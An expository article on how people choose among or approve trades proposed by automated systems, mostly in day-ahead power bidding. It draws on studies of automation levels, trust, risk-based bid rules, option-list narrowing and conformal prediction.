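# Human Choice and Approval in Automated Trading

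## What it means for a person to choose or approve a machine's trade

In automated trading, computer programs decide on purchases and sales in a market, carry them out, or both. Some programs act alone. Others compute one or more possible trades and wait for a person to pick one, change it or turn it down. That person is the operator, who may be a trader at a bank, a portfolio manager, someone who sells a power station's output or a private investor with a savings plan. A proposal is a specific trade, bid, allocation or strategy that the program presents to the operator, and an option set is the alternatives on the screen at one time.

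One river system in south-western Norway has three linked reservoirs and two hydropower plants. Each day, the producer has to tell the Nordic power exchange, Nord Pool, how much electricity it will sell in each hour of the next day, before the price and the inflow to the reservoirs are known. In *Rolling Horizon Simulator for Evaluation of Bidding Strategies for Reservoir Hydro*, Riddervold, Aasgård and colleagues compared two ways of making that bid. In the first, an optimisation program uses a single forecast of price and inflow to set a fixed volume for each hour. In the second, the program uses nine scenarios (three prices combined with three inflows) to produce a curve for each hour, so that the volume sold depends on the price. The producer can submit only one bid a day, as the journal article *A supervised learning approach for optimal selection of bidding strategies* (2020) points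 out, so somebody has to choose between the two methods.

The simulation covered every day of 2018. Fixed volumes did better on 175 days and the curves on 190. Over the year, fixed volumes earned €62,000 less than a perfect bid made with full knowledge of prices and inflow, and the curves earned €56,000 less. These losses were 0.65% and 0.59% of the year's income. Always sending the curves would therefore have been slightly better than always sending fixed volumes, and picking the better method each day would have been better still.

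Riddervold, Riemer-Sørensen and colleagues (2020) tried to automate this choice in *A gradient boosting approach for optimal selection of bidding strategies*. They extended the simulation to 2016 and 2017 and trained a selector, a machine-learning model that predicts which of the two bids will do better the next day. The choice matters much more on some days than on others. On 2 July 2017, the fixed volumes fell €69 short of the perfect bid and the curves fell €138 short. Two days later, the shortfalls were €31 for the fixed volumes and €30 for the curves. Neither study recorded what human planners chose, so the figures describe the choice planners face but not how well they make it.

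### From forecast to order

A trade of this kind starts with forecasts, which a decision rule turns into a bid. The producer sends the bid to the exchange before the deadline, and the exchange matches all the bids and publishes a price. The producer learns only then how much power it has sold, and it plans production again to deliver that amount.

Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, describe a live contest in which teams spent three months forecasting the output of 3.6 gigawatts of British wind and solar power and bidding it into the day-ahead market. Forecasts were due at 09:20 UTC each day. For every half-hour, a team gave nine figures: the output that the farms had a 10% chance of falling below, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. The bid was a separate problem, because the market settles any gap between the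 bid and the actual output at a different price, so a team could forecast well and still bid badly. Browell and colleagues say that people generally make such decisions, though software increasingly supports or automates them.

The contest also gives some idea of what a person can add to automated trading. In January 2024 a cable fault cut the amount of power that the portfolio's wind farm could export. Public notices reported the fault, as market rules require, but neither the organisers nor the teams were watching them, and the organisers had to restart the contest. A professional forecaster would have known about the fault. But human error can also make results worse, as it did for a short period in early May for the team that won the forecasting track.

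Deciding what to trade and executing the order are separate jobs. Execution is easy in a daily power auction, where someone only has to upload the bid in time, but on a stock exchange it is often harder than the decision. A fund manager who approves the purchase of 200,000 shares will usually hand the order to another program, which splits it into small orders and places them over several hours so that the purchase does not drive up the price. The manager has approved the overall purchase but not each small order, a distinction that also matters for the legal definition of algorithmic trading.

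### Levels of automation

The usual scale for dividing work between a person and a machine comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people steer remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels from full manual control to full automation. Applied to a daily power bid, they look roughly like this:

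| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The trader reads the forecasts and writes the bid |
| 2 | Lists the alternatives | The program displays every bid it can construct |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The program displays two bids |
| 4 | Suggests one | The program marks one bid as the better |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | The program sends the bid after a click |
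| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes in time | The program sends the bid at a set hour unless the trader cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | The program sends the bid and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs only on request | The program keeps a log that the trader can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs only when its own rules call for it | The program raises an alert when losses pass a limit |
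| 10 | Acts without regard to the operator | The program bids and offers no way to intervene |

If the operator does nothing, the machine makes no trade at level 5 but goes ahead with the trade at level 6. Which default is safer depends on the market. A hydropower producer that misses the auction while its reservoirs are full may have to let water run past the turbines. In the British contest, teams could miss up to five submissions, and the organisers filled the gaps using a standard benchmark method.

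Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, revised the scale by applying it separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* explains that a system can automate each function to a different degree. In the Norwegian planner's case, choosing an action is at level 3, or level 4 once the selector marks one bid as the better, but software has already done nearly all of the analysis. The planner can pick either bid but has little means of knowing whether a third would have beaten both.

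Most trading systems that leave a person some control use one of four arrangements. In one, at levels 2 to 4, the operator chooses from a set of options, and no trade happens until they pick. In another, at level 5, the operator approves a single proposal. This takes less effort, but the screen shows no rival proposal, so the operator has to compare the trade with doing nothing or with whatever alternative comes to mind.

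When a person selects a strategy that then runs alone, the choice of strategy belongs at levels 2 to 4 of the scale, while every trade that follows belongs at level 7 or above. A private investor who picks a cautious portfolio from a menu of three, and lets software rebalance it for ten years, has made one decision that governs hundreds of trades. The Norwegian bid curves work partly the same way, because a planner who sends them agrees to a set of conditional sales and learns the volumes afterwards. In an example from December 2018 that Riddervold and colleagues give, a price of €46.3 would have committed a plant to 18.5 megawatts in the first hour of the day but only 13.3 in the ninth, when the forecast price was higher.

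The remaining arrangement is supervision with a stop switch, in which the program trades at level 7 or above while the operator watches and can halt it. Halting the program prevents further trades but doesn't undo completed ones, so the的switch's value depends on how quickly the operator notices trouble. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that, with other kinds of automation, people who take over from a failed system can be slower or less accurate than people who never had automated support. It also cites a meta-analysis in which this disadvantage grew as the automation did more of the work. The leading explanation is that supervisors lose track of the situation.

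There is little evidence from trading itself. In *Exploring Automated Trading*, Li ran two simulated-trading experiments with 24 participants each. In one condition of the first experiment, participants watched an unfamiliar algorithm trade and had to detect its faults. Displays that Li had designed for unexpected situations did not help them. In the second experiment, after Li had corrected flaws in the automation, the same displays significantly improved fault detection.

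### How fast a person can approve

Whether a person can approve every trade depends on how long each proposal stays good and how many arrive. A person can easily approve daily rebalancing and day-ahead power bids because the proposal comes once a day, the deadline is fixed, and the operator can spend an hour on it if necessary. A British day-ahead bid covers 48 half-hours, but the trader can approve them as one package.

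A person cannot approve each trade when trades happen in milliseconds. Reacting to an expected signal takes a person roughly a quarter of a second, in which time a program that acts every millisecond has acted 250 times. Choosing takes longer than reacting. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe the Hick–Hyman law, under which the difficulty of a response grows with the entropy of the situation, a measure of uncertainty about which response will be needed. For *n* equally likely alternatives the entropy is log₂ *n*, so going from two options to four adds as much difficulty as going from four to eight. They also describe a refractory period, a short time after one signal in which a person cannot properly respond to the next. Both findings concern quick, simple responses. Judging a trade also requires reading and thinking, so it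 takes considerably longer.

A system can propose too many trades for an operator to review, even if there is time to review any one of them. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each proposal can review 960 in an eight-hour day without a break. If the system proposes several thousand, the operator can either approve most of them unread or approve something broader than a single trade, such as a strategy or a cap on losses. In fast markets, people therefore make their choices before trading starts and can stop it while it runs.

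### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief that the system will perform well when something is at stake, while reliance is behaviour, that is, whether the operator follows the system. Operators often have one without the other. A planner may doubt the selector but follow it because the deadline is ten minutes away, or may trust it but still override it (reject, change or replace what it proposed or was doing) because a manager prefers fixed volumes. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that the literature confuses appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. They also describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. This brought people's confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its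 advice.

A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs, whatever anyone believes about it. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence of that performance and would fall if the system were worse. Statistical tests can check whether trust meets this condition. Appropriate reliance means accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, and operators make both kinds of error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the idea to early studies of computerised decision aids, whose users followed advice even when it was clearly wrong. Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the person.

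An operator could easily trust the Norwegian selector more than is justified. Riddervold and colleagues first tested it on randomly chosen days from 2016 to 2018, after training it on the other days, and it picked the better bid 62% of the time. This random split put days from the same season of the same year into both groups, so information about the test period leaked into the training. When the researchers trained the selector on 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 2018, its accuracy fell to 56%, which they call "barely better than random guessing". Choosing the curves every day would have scored 52%. Even 56% is an overestimate, because they scaled the inputs with averages for the whole year, which nobody has until the year is over. They advise producers to consider running such a model alongside the existing system for at least a year.

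Distrust can also be justified. The same researchers trained a recurrent neural network, a model for sequential data, on the first two years. In 2018 it picked the better bid 57% of the time, but following it would have lost more money than sending the curves every day, because a wrong pick on an expensive day can lose more than several right picks on cheap days save. A planner who ignored this network would not be showing algorithm aversion, since the network did worse than the simplest alternative.

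Giving operators a choice raises two separate questions. The first is whether it makes them trust the system more. The second is whether it makes their trust track the system's performance, so that they rely on it when it is good and stop when it is not. If a bank adds an approval button and finds that its traders like the system better, it has some evidence that they trust it more, but it has learned nothing about whether their trust tracks the system's performance.

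People don't always prefer the kind of machine help that works best. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games each, in groups of three, with coloured chips worth different amounts to different players. A language model offered a different kind of help in each game, based on Sheridan and Verplank's scale: it recommended moves, commented on moves the player had drafted, or made the move itself if the player delegated it. The recommending version was the favourite of 44% of players and the delegating version of 19%, but groups gained significantly more in total only with the delegating version. The model's offers created more joint value than the players' own in all three versions, but players who made the final decision often changed or ignored them. A chip game is very different from professional trading, and the clear gain was to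 the group, while the evidence that delegating benefited the individual player was only suggestive.

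## How the system computes the options and decides how many to show

Like the Norwegian hydropower producer, a wind producer has to bid a day ahead, without knowing the next day's weather. Its trading program has a forecast of how likely each level of output is, and usually a price forecast as well. The program works out what each bid would earn in each outcome. It can then recommend a single bid or list several with different risks.

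### What a bid earns

In most US power markets, the producer sells the quantity it bid at the day-ahead price. It then buys any shortfall, or sells any surplus, at the real-time price. A market may also charge a penalty on every megawatt-hour (MWh) of difference, in either direction. Bessa (2022), in *Decision-making in energy markets under uncertainty*, gives the profit for one hour as:

*profit = day-ahead price × bid + real-time price × (delivery − bid) − penalty × |delivery − bid|*

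Suppose a producer bids 10 MWh at a day-ahead price of $50 per MWh but delivers only 8. The real-time price is $60 per MWh and the penalty is $5 per MWh. The producer earns $500 from the bid but pays $120 for the missing 2 MWh and a $10 penalty, which leaves $370. A bid of exactly 8 MWh would have earned $400. If the real-time price had been $30, the same shortfall would have left $430, so a producer in this kind of market can gain by delivering less than it bid.

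Botterud, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Use of Wind Power Forecasting in Operational Decisions*, draw a surprising conclusion from this formula. Without a penalty, the bid with the highest average profit depends only on prices. A producer that expects the day-ahead price to be the higher one should bid its full capacity, and one that expects the real-time price to be higher should bid nothing. The wind forecast affects the bid only if there is a penalty or the producer cares about risk. The same group's journal article, *Wind Power Trading under Uncertainty in LMP Markets* (2012), reports a similar result for a large US wind farm: without a penalty, price expectations largely drive the bid. (LMP stands for locational marginal price, the price of power at one point on the grid.)

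In 2008, a producer on Nord Pool could never do better than to bid exactly what it would produce, because the market paid for a surplus at or below the day-ahead price and charged for a shortfall at or above it. Under rules like these, the bid that earns the most on average is a quantile of the output forecast, meaning a level that output has a given chance of falling below.

To see why, take a producer that raises its bid by one MWh. If output turns out to be below the bid, the change adds the unit cost of a shortfall, *c*⁻. If output turns out to be above it, the change saves the unit cost of a surplus, *c*⁺. Raising the bid pays until the two effects balance, which happens at the quantity *q* where

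*F(q) = c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻)*

and *F(q)* is the probability that output is at or below *q*. If a surplus costs €4 per MWh and a shortfall €12, the fraction is 4/16, so the producer should bid the quantity that output has a 25% chance of falling below. The bid is low because running short costs three times as much as having power left over. The program has to forecast these two costs as well as the wind.

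In *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts*, Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson (2013) prove the result for a producer too small to move prices and test it on ten months of data from eastern Denmark in 2008. Compared with bidding the point forecast (the single expected output), the quantile bid cut imbalance costs by 11%. Total revenue rose by only about 0.5%, because imbalance costs were small relative to revenue. Even these gains may be overstated, since the simulated producer had forecasts of the system's imbalance made one hour ahead, which no real bidder has the day before.

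The quantile bid did better when the researchers kept it within 20% of the point forecast, and imbalance costs then fell by almost 25%. If the forecasts had been correct, this limit could only have reduced average profit. But without the limit, the rule bid nearly full capacity or nearly nothing when the forecasts made one direction of imbalance look much safer than the other, and a wrong forecast caused a very large loss in a single hour.

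### Three decision rules

The quantile formula minimises average cost but does not account for how bad the worst hours are. Botterud and colleagues' model lets the producer take risk into account. It combines 1,000 scenarios for wind output with 1,000 for prices and computes each bid's profit in every scenario, then ranks the bids by one of three rules.

The expected-profit rule picks the bid with the highest average profit across all the scenarios. Another rule maximises expected profit plus *w* times the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average profit in the worst 5% of scenarios. A higher *w* makes those scenarios count for more, and at *w* = 0 the two rules are the same.

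The remaining rule maximises expected utility. It converts each profit into a score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores:

*U = (1 − e^(βx)) / (1 − e^β)*

Here *x* is the profit's position between the lowest possible (0) and the highest possible (1), and *β* is the producer's attitude to risk. At *β* = −3, a profit halfway up the range has a utility of 0.82. An even gamble between the best and worst profits has an expected utility of 0.5, so a risk-averse producer prefers the guaranteed halfway profit. At *β* = 3, the halfway profit has a utility of 0.18, so the gamble is the better choice.

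Botterud and colleagues applied all three to a hypothetical Illinois wind farm. For one hour on 9 October 2006, the forecast output was 17.4% of capacity. The expected day-ahead price was $25.49 and the expected real-time price was $23.96, but the real-time price was far more volatile. Profits and CVaR are in dollars per megawatt of capacity.

| Rule | Bid without penalty | Expected profit | CVaR | Bid with $5 penalty | Expected profit | CVaR |
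|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 100% | 6.52 | −36.0 | 21% | 4.44 | −6.47 |
| Expected profit + 0.1 × CVaR | 2% | 4.79 | −0.14 | 9% | 4.25 | −2.17 |
| Utility, risk-averse (*β* = −3) | 39% | 5.45 | −11.9 | 19% | 4.43 | −5.75 |
| Utility, risk-prone (*β* = 3) | 100% | 6.52 | −36.0 | 100% | 2.45 | −40.6 |

Without a penalty, a price difference of $1.53 is enough to make a full-capacity bid the most profitable on average, although the farm will probably produce less than a fifth of its capacity. The producer would have to buy back most of what it sold, and if the real-time price jumped, it would lose a lot of money. With a penalty of $5 per MWh, most of the bids move close to the forecast.

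### From one rule to a list

Because the program has no measure of how much the operator dislikes risk, it can solve the CVaR problem repeatedly with different values of *w* and show the resulting bids side by side. From each bid to the next, expected profit falls and CVaR improves. The operator decides how much expected profit to give up for a better CVaR.

The spacing of the weights affects which bids appear. If the Illinois producer had only the three different no-penalty bids in the table, the 100% bid would score best for any *w* below about 0.044, the 2% bid for any *w* above about 0.056, and the 39% bid only between those values. A program that raised *w* in steps of 0.1 would go from bidding full capacity to bidding 2% of it, and the operator would never see the 39% bid. Choosing the weights so that the resulting risks are evenly spaced avoids this problem.

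The program should remove dominated options before showing the list. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both expected profit and CVaR and better on at least one. With the $5 penalty, the risk-prone rule's 100% bid has an expected profit of $2.45 and a CVaR of −$40.6. The expected-profit rule's 21% bid is better on both measures, at $4.44 and −$6.47, so a trader who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose the 100% bid. The remaining bids form the efficient frontier.

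When the options are separate trades rather than quantities on a continuous scale, varying *w* can miss some that belong on the list. Suppose trade A has an expected profit of 10 and a CVaR of −10, trade B has 4 and −5, and trade C has 0 and 0. None dominates another, so all three belong on the list. But A scores higher than B whenever *w* is below 1.2, and C scores higher than B whenever *w* is above 0.8, so no weight selects B. A program can find such trades by checking every pair for dominance.

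The expected profits and CVaRs on the screen are forecasts. Botterud and colleagues tested their rules on a month of data, with wind from October 2006 and prices from October 2009. With the $5 penalty, the expected-profit rule earned $6,304 per megawatt with an hourly CVaR of −$7.88. The CVaR rule with *w* = 0.3 earned $6,418 with a CVaR of −$2.22, so an operator who accepted more risk for a higher expected profit would have earned less. Bidding the point forecast earned the most, $6,518. The researchers think inaccurate price forecasts probably explain these results. Their price model was simple, and one month is a short test.

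### What a choice between two bids reveals

Bessa gives a smaller example that shows the link between a choice and an attitude to risk more clearly. It comes from an experiment on forecast displays, in which very strong wind may force an offshore wind farm to shut down. Selling 100% of the expected output pays 5,000 if the turbines keep running and −5,000 if they shut down. Selling 50% pays 2,500 or 0.

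If the probability of a shutdown is *p*, the expected payoffs are:

- selling 100%: 5,000(1 − *p*) − 5,000*p* = 5,000 − 10,000*p*
- selling 50%: 2,500(1 − *p*) = 2,500 − 2,500*p*

Selling everything and selling half pay the same on average when 2,500 = 7,500*p*, so *p* = 1/3. Selling everything pays more when *p* is lower, and selling half pays more when *p* is higher.

Now suppose the forecast gives a shutdown probability of 20%. The worst 20% of cases are then exactly the shutdowns, so the CVaR is −5,000 for the full bid and 0 for the half bid.

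| | Sell 100% | Sell 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −5,000 | 0 |
| Score at *w* = 0.1 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Score at *w* = 0.2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Score at *w* = 0.3 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The scores 3,000 − 5,000*w* and 2,000 are equal at *w* = 0.2. An operator who sells everything is acting as if *w* were below 0.2, and one who sells half is acting as if it were above. Further choices narrow the range. When the shutdown probability is 30%, the two scores are equal at *w* = 0.05, so an operator who sells half when the probability is 30% and everything when it is 20% has a *w* between 0.05 and 0.2.

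A program could use such choices to learn an operator's attitude to risk. Tao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Bidding Strategy for Distributed Energy Resources*, similarly infer risk preferences from people's past bids for small power sources in local energy markets. But the inference works only if the operator believes the forecast. An operator who isn't averse to risk but thinks the real chance of a shutdown is 40% will also sell half. The program can't tell caution from disagreement by the choice alone, and if it mistakes disagreement for caution, it will offer cautious bids to an operator who only thought that one forecast was wrong.

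The value of *w* also means little without knowing what share of the worst cases CVaR covers. If CVaR covered the worst 40% of cases instead of the worst 20%, half of those cases would be ordinary days. The full bid's CVaR would rise to 0 and the half bid's to 1,250. The switch would then come at *w* = 0.8, which is four times as large, even though the operator's behaviour would be the same.

### How many options to show

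Adding an option does not always give the operator a useful new choice. Suppose the program adds a 75% bid that pays 3,750 or −2,500, halfway between the other two. At a 20% shutdown probability, its score is 2,500 − 2,500*w*. This is lower than the full bid's score when *w* is less than 0.2 and lower than the half bid's when *w* is more than 0.2. All three scores are equal when *w* is exactly 0.2. For an operator who judges bids by this score, the extra line takes time to read and is never the only best choice.

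Choice overload occurs when a longer list makes people choose worse or put off choosing. WatersTechnology's *Option Overload* reports a similar complaint from two traders at investment firms about the execution algorithms that brokers offer them. They said that the menu tended to be too long and overwhelming, and that the short description of each algorithm wasn't enough to understand how it would perform in real markets. Their complaint is partly about missing information, so a shorter menu of equally obscure algorithms might not help. Two traders' opinions also can't establish whether long menus lead to worse trades.

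One way to shorten a list is to keep only the options that the program scores close to its favourite. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, turn this into a precise rule. An AI agent scores every available action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. It adds a small random boost to every score except the best, then shows each action whose boosted score is within a distance *ε* (epsilon) of the best. In symbols, an action with score *s* appears if

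*s + W ≥ 1 − ε*

where *W* is the boost. Epsilon therefore controls how much choice the person has. At *ε* = 0 the person sees little more than the agent's favourite, and at *ε* = 1 they see everything.

In an example without the boost, five possible orders have scores of 1.0, 0.93, 0.80, 0.35 and 0. With *ε* = 0.05, the operator sees only the top order. An *ε* of 0.1 gives two orders, 0.25 gives three, 0.7 gives four and 1 gives all five. The number of orders also depends on how close the other scores are to the top one. On a day when the scores are 1.0, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0, an *ε* of 0.1 gives four orders instead of two.

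The random boost makes an order's chance of appearing in the list change gradually with *ε*. Without the boost, the 0.93 order would suddenly enter the list when *ε* reached 0.07. With a boost of the size that Straitouri and colleagues used, it appears about one time in twenty at *ε* = 0.05, and more often as *ε* rises. They prove that nearby values of *ε* therefore give similar average results, so testing one value also gives information about its neighbours.

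This makes it possible to search efficiently for the best *ε*. The search treats each value as an arm of a slot machine, whose payout a player can learn only by pulling it. This is known as a bandit problem. The search starts with the ranges 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and tests the middle of each, 0.25 and 0.75, by having people perform the task with those settings. It discards ranges with clearly worse results, halves the others and tests the new midpoints more often. The study tested each midpoint 4 times in the first round, 16 times in the second and 64 times in the third. The search continues until it has used all its allotted tests.

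### The wildfire experiment

Straitouri and colleagues tested the system with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game on a grid of 100 tiles. At every step, the player put out the fire in one burning tile, while fire could spread from the others to healthy tiles next to them. The system faded out the burning tiles that the player was not allowed to choose. The agent behind the system was a neural network trained by trial and error to estimate how good each move was.

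At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people who chose freely among all the burning tiles, and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone, a small but statistically significant improvement. The best values of *ε* were around 0.08 to 0.12, which in the five-order example would usually mean showing two orders. Since players lost points for each tile that caught fire, the two percentages imply that the agent alone would have achieved about 28 of the 30 percentage points gained over people choosing freely, so most of the benefit came from keeping people away from poor moves and a little from letting them choose among good ones.

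People with the full set did much worse, but this is not evidence of choice overload, because shortening the list also removed bad moves. To isolate overload, an experiment would have to lengthen the list without changing the quality of its options.

The experiment is limited as evidence about trading because the game had no prices or competitors, and fire spread by the same rules in every round. Players also could not choose an option outside the set. If a trading program missed something like the cable fault in the British contest, it would give a low score to the small bid that had become correct, and the rule might remove the option that an informed operator wanted. A trading system could let operators override the list, but the experiment did not test this, and people who can override it might often choose something worse.

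The researchers note that their method uses one *ε* for every situation and needs separate actions, whereas a power bid can be any quantity. They also note that the best *ε* does at least as well on average as the agent or the person alone, because the range from 0 to 1 includes both. This holds for the conditions in which the best *ε* was measured, and the best value can change if the market, the program or the operators change.

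Finding it would also take many trials. In one of the researchers' runs, based on data from the game, the search was limited to 30,000 rounds. A desk that makes one day-ahead decision a day would need more than 80 years to collect that many. A backtest, which simulates a strategy's performance on past data, could supply the market outcomes but not the choices operators would have made from lists they never saw.

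Rescaling the scores may also cause trouble. Suppose the five orders have expected profits of €100, €93, €80, €35 and €0, which give the scores in the example. If the program then adds a sixth order with an expected loss of €900, the first five scores become 1.0, 0.993, 0.98, 0.935 and 0.9. At *ε* = 0.1 the list grows from two orders to five, although the expected profits of those five have not changed. A trading desk would do better to set the distance in money.

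### Conformal prediction sets

A program can use conformal prediction to set the distance from its own past errors, instead of searching for the distance that gives people the best results. For each past day, it records the gap between its top score and the score it gave the order that turned out best. To include the best order 90% of the time, it sorts the gaps from 99 past days and uses the 90th smallest as its cut-off. If that gap is 0.22, the program shows every order scored within 0.22 of the top, which means three orders in the five-order example. A program that has often been wrong gets a larger cut-off and shows longer lists.

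The method also works for forecasts. *The Cost of Coverage* (Somers, 2026) applies it to the output of two British wind farms. Each forecast comes with a band that should contain the actual output 90% of the time. For every past forecast, the program measures how far the output fell outside the band, counting the distance as negative if the output was inside. It then moves both edges of the new band outwards by the appropriate quantile of these distances. If the quantile is 3 megawatts, a band of 20 to 40 megawatts becomes 17 to 43.

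The method is attractive because its guarantee holds for any forecasting model, however poor. But the guarantee covers only the average over all cases, so a band can be too wide on calm days and too narrow on stormy ones. It also requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information, as if someone had shuffled the past and future days together. Wind data violate this condition because one windy hour tends to follow another and because the seasons differ. Market data violate it when fuel prices, rules or the behaviour of other traders change, which makes past errors a poor guide to future ones.

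In Somers's test, the corrected bands contained the output about 90% of the time overall. But when the wind was strong and the weather forecast had predicted only average wind, day-ahead coverage fell to about 55%. Calibrating separately for low, medium and high forecast wind improved coverage when the forecast was right, but couldn't help when the forecast put the day in the wrong group.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, found a larger failure in forecasts of British day-ahead power prices. They corrected a neural network's 90% bands over a full year that the model had not trained on, and average coverage returned to its target. But in the hours when a bid can lose the most money, those with prices above £200 per MWh, the bands contained the price only 19% of the time, compared with 12% before the correction. The method applied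 one adjustment, learned from all the hours together, to every hour, so it gave no indication of when a spike was likely.

Adaptive methods keep adjusting the band as results arrive. Adaptive conformal inference, for example, widens it after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Somers found that even the best adaptive method, chosen in hindsight, made day-ahead forecasts 1% worse, though it improved the overall score for forecasts 30 minutes ahead by 3.5%. A day-ahead bidder learns about a mistake only after submitting at least one more bid, so conditions may have changed by the time the correction arrives.

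Even a set that always contains the best order leaves the operator with a difficult choice. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set does not indicate which of its members is more credible. An operator given probabilities can work out the expected profit of each order, but one given only a set might use it to check a decision they had already made, or pick whichever order they like best. An operator with a 90% guarantee that the best order is among three still doesn't know how much the other two would lose.

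When the number of options varies, the operator can usefully take a long list as a sign that the program is unsure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment meant to separate the effect of this signal from the effect of seeing several alternatives. Some participants got no help, some got a list of fixed length, and some got a conformal set, whose length varied. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. The researchers expected the lists to improve accuracy, but thought they could make people either faster, by narrowing the search, or slower, by giving them more to think about. As the title indicates, they concluded that conformal sets help. This finding may not carry over to trading, because the tasks had right answers, whereas a sensible trade can still lose money.

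Conformal methods have also produced gains in trading without a person choosing anything. *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) used them to forecast prices for a simulated battery that bought and sold power, and an ensemble of methods increased its returns. The result supports using conformal methods in the program that computes the options, but it does not show whether operators choose better trades from a conformal list.

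### When every option shares the same error

A list can look varied even though every item on it depends on the same forecast. In the two-bid example, the operator sees expected payoffs of 3,000 and 2,000 because the forecast gives a 20% chance of a shutdown. If the true chance is 50%, the correct figures are 0 and 1,250, so both displayed payoffs are far too high and the bids are in the wrong order. Adding ten more bids with different values of *w* would not reveal the mistake, because the program would compute all their payoffs from the same 20%.

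Agrawal and O'Sullivan's results suggest combining the neural network with a different kind of model. They also tested a quantile regression forest, which builds its forecasts from prices that have actually occurred. On the usual measure of overall accuracy, the two models differed by a statistically insignificant 4.4%. When the price was above £200 per MWh, though, the network's bands contained it 12% of the time and the forest's 71%, because the forest kept past spikes in its forecasts and the network smoothed them away. Combining the two raised the network's 12% to 65% and was also more accurate overall. Adding a third model further improved forecasts for ordinary hours but not for spikes, so Agrawal and O'Sullivan attribute the gain to the differences between the models rather than their number.

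Their study concerned forecasts and did not involve an operator or a list of bids, but it gives a reason to build some of the options from models that fail in different circumstances, and to tell the operator which model produced each option. When a forest-based bid and a network-based bid differ sharply, the operator learns that the forecast is in doubt. A difference between two bids from the same model with different risk weights does not show this, because they will differ even when the forecast is perfect. Using different models is not enough on its own, because they can share a faulty input, such as the weather forecasts that missed the strong winds in Somers's data.

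Jónsson, Ryan and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Averse Bidding of Wind Power*, point out that wind farms in the same region tend to produce a lot or a little at the same time. If many of them use the same bidding strategy, they will all miss their bids in the same direction, which makes the market more likely to penalise that direction. A bid that would have been safe for one small producer then becomes expensive for all of them. An operator cannot see this risk in an option list that is computed as if producers' bids had no effect on market prices.

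## What the operator is told about each option

A trading screen can show a forecast range, the model's confidence score, reasons for the proposal, and the expected gain and loss next to each option. Each comes from a different calculation and can mislead the operator in a different way.

### Forecast ranges

A range shows how far the output could differ from the point forecast. One way to compute it is to run the weather forecast many times, with different models or slightly different starting conditions. *Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative* (Möhrlen and Fleischhut, 2020) describes a display built from 75 such forecasts. Its nine lines run from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and 15 of the 75 forecasts fall below the 20th percentile line, for example. When the lines lie far apart, the operator can see that a large bid is risky, even if the average forecast looks good.

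A program can also build a range from its past errors, as conformal prediction does. *Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts in the Electric Power Industry* (Bessa, Möhrlen and colleagues, 2017) argues that such a range should be called a forecast interval only if its width depends on conditions such as the forecast wind speed and direction.

Even a good range can mislead about an event that could happen in any of several hours. Suppose 15 of the 75 forecasts show a wind farm shutting down in each of three stormy hours. The chance of a shutdown at some point is 20% if the same 15 forecasts show it every hour, but 60% if a different 15 show it each hour. The percentile lines can look the same in both cases because they describe each hour separately.

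### The wind-trading experiment

Möhrlen, Bessa and Fleischhut tested whether such ranges help people trade in an experiment published in 2022. Players faced the two-bid choice described earlier, selling either all or half of a wind farm's expected output, with a break-even shutdown risk of one third. They played 12 cases taken from real forecasts. In each case, they first made a decision using single-value forecasts, three for power and one for wind speed. They then saw the percentile lines and could change their decision.

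Bessa describes the 105 players as coming from the energy industry, but IEA Wind Task 36's *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experiments* (2020) states that they were anonymous and that the organisers saved no information about them. Task 36, the International Energy Agency's working group on wind forecasting, announced the game to its own community, so most players probably did work in energy, but nobody can check how many traded for a living.

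Players changed 18% of their decisions, or about two of the 12 each, and 90% of players changed at least one. The changes were concentrated in a few cases. In one case 48% of players changed their minds, and in three others between 23% and 30% did. The share of correct decisions rose, and average income rose slightly. With the percentile lines, 70% of players finished with the same income or more, and 30% finished with less.

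The players liked the lines much more than these results suggest. When asked what they would want for such decisions, 93% preferred some kind of probabilistic forecast, and nobody wanted single-value forecasts alone. If everyone answered the question, at least 23% of the players preferred a kind of forecast that had just cost them money. Their preference could still be sensible, because one bad result in 12 cases may be bad luck. But a company that asked its traders whether they liked the new display would have learned almost nothing about whether it improved their trading.

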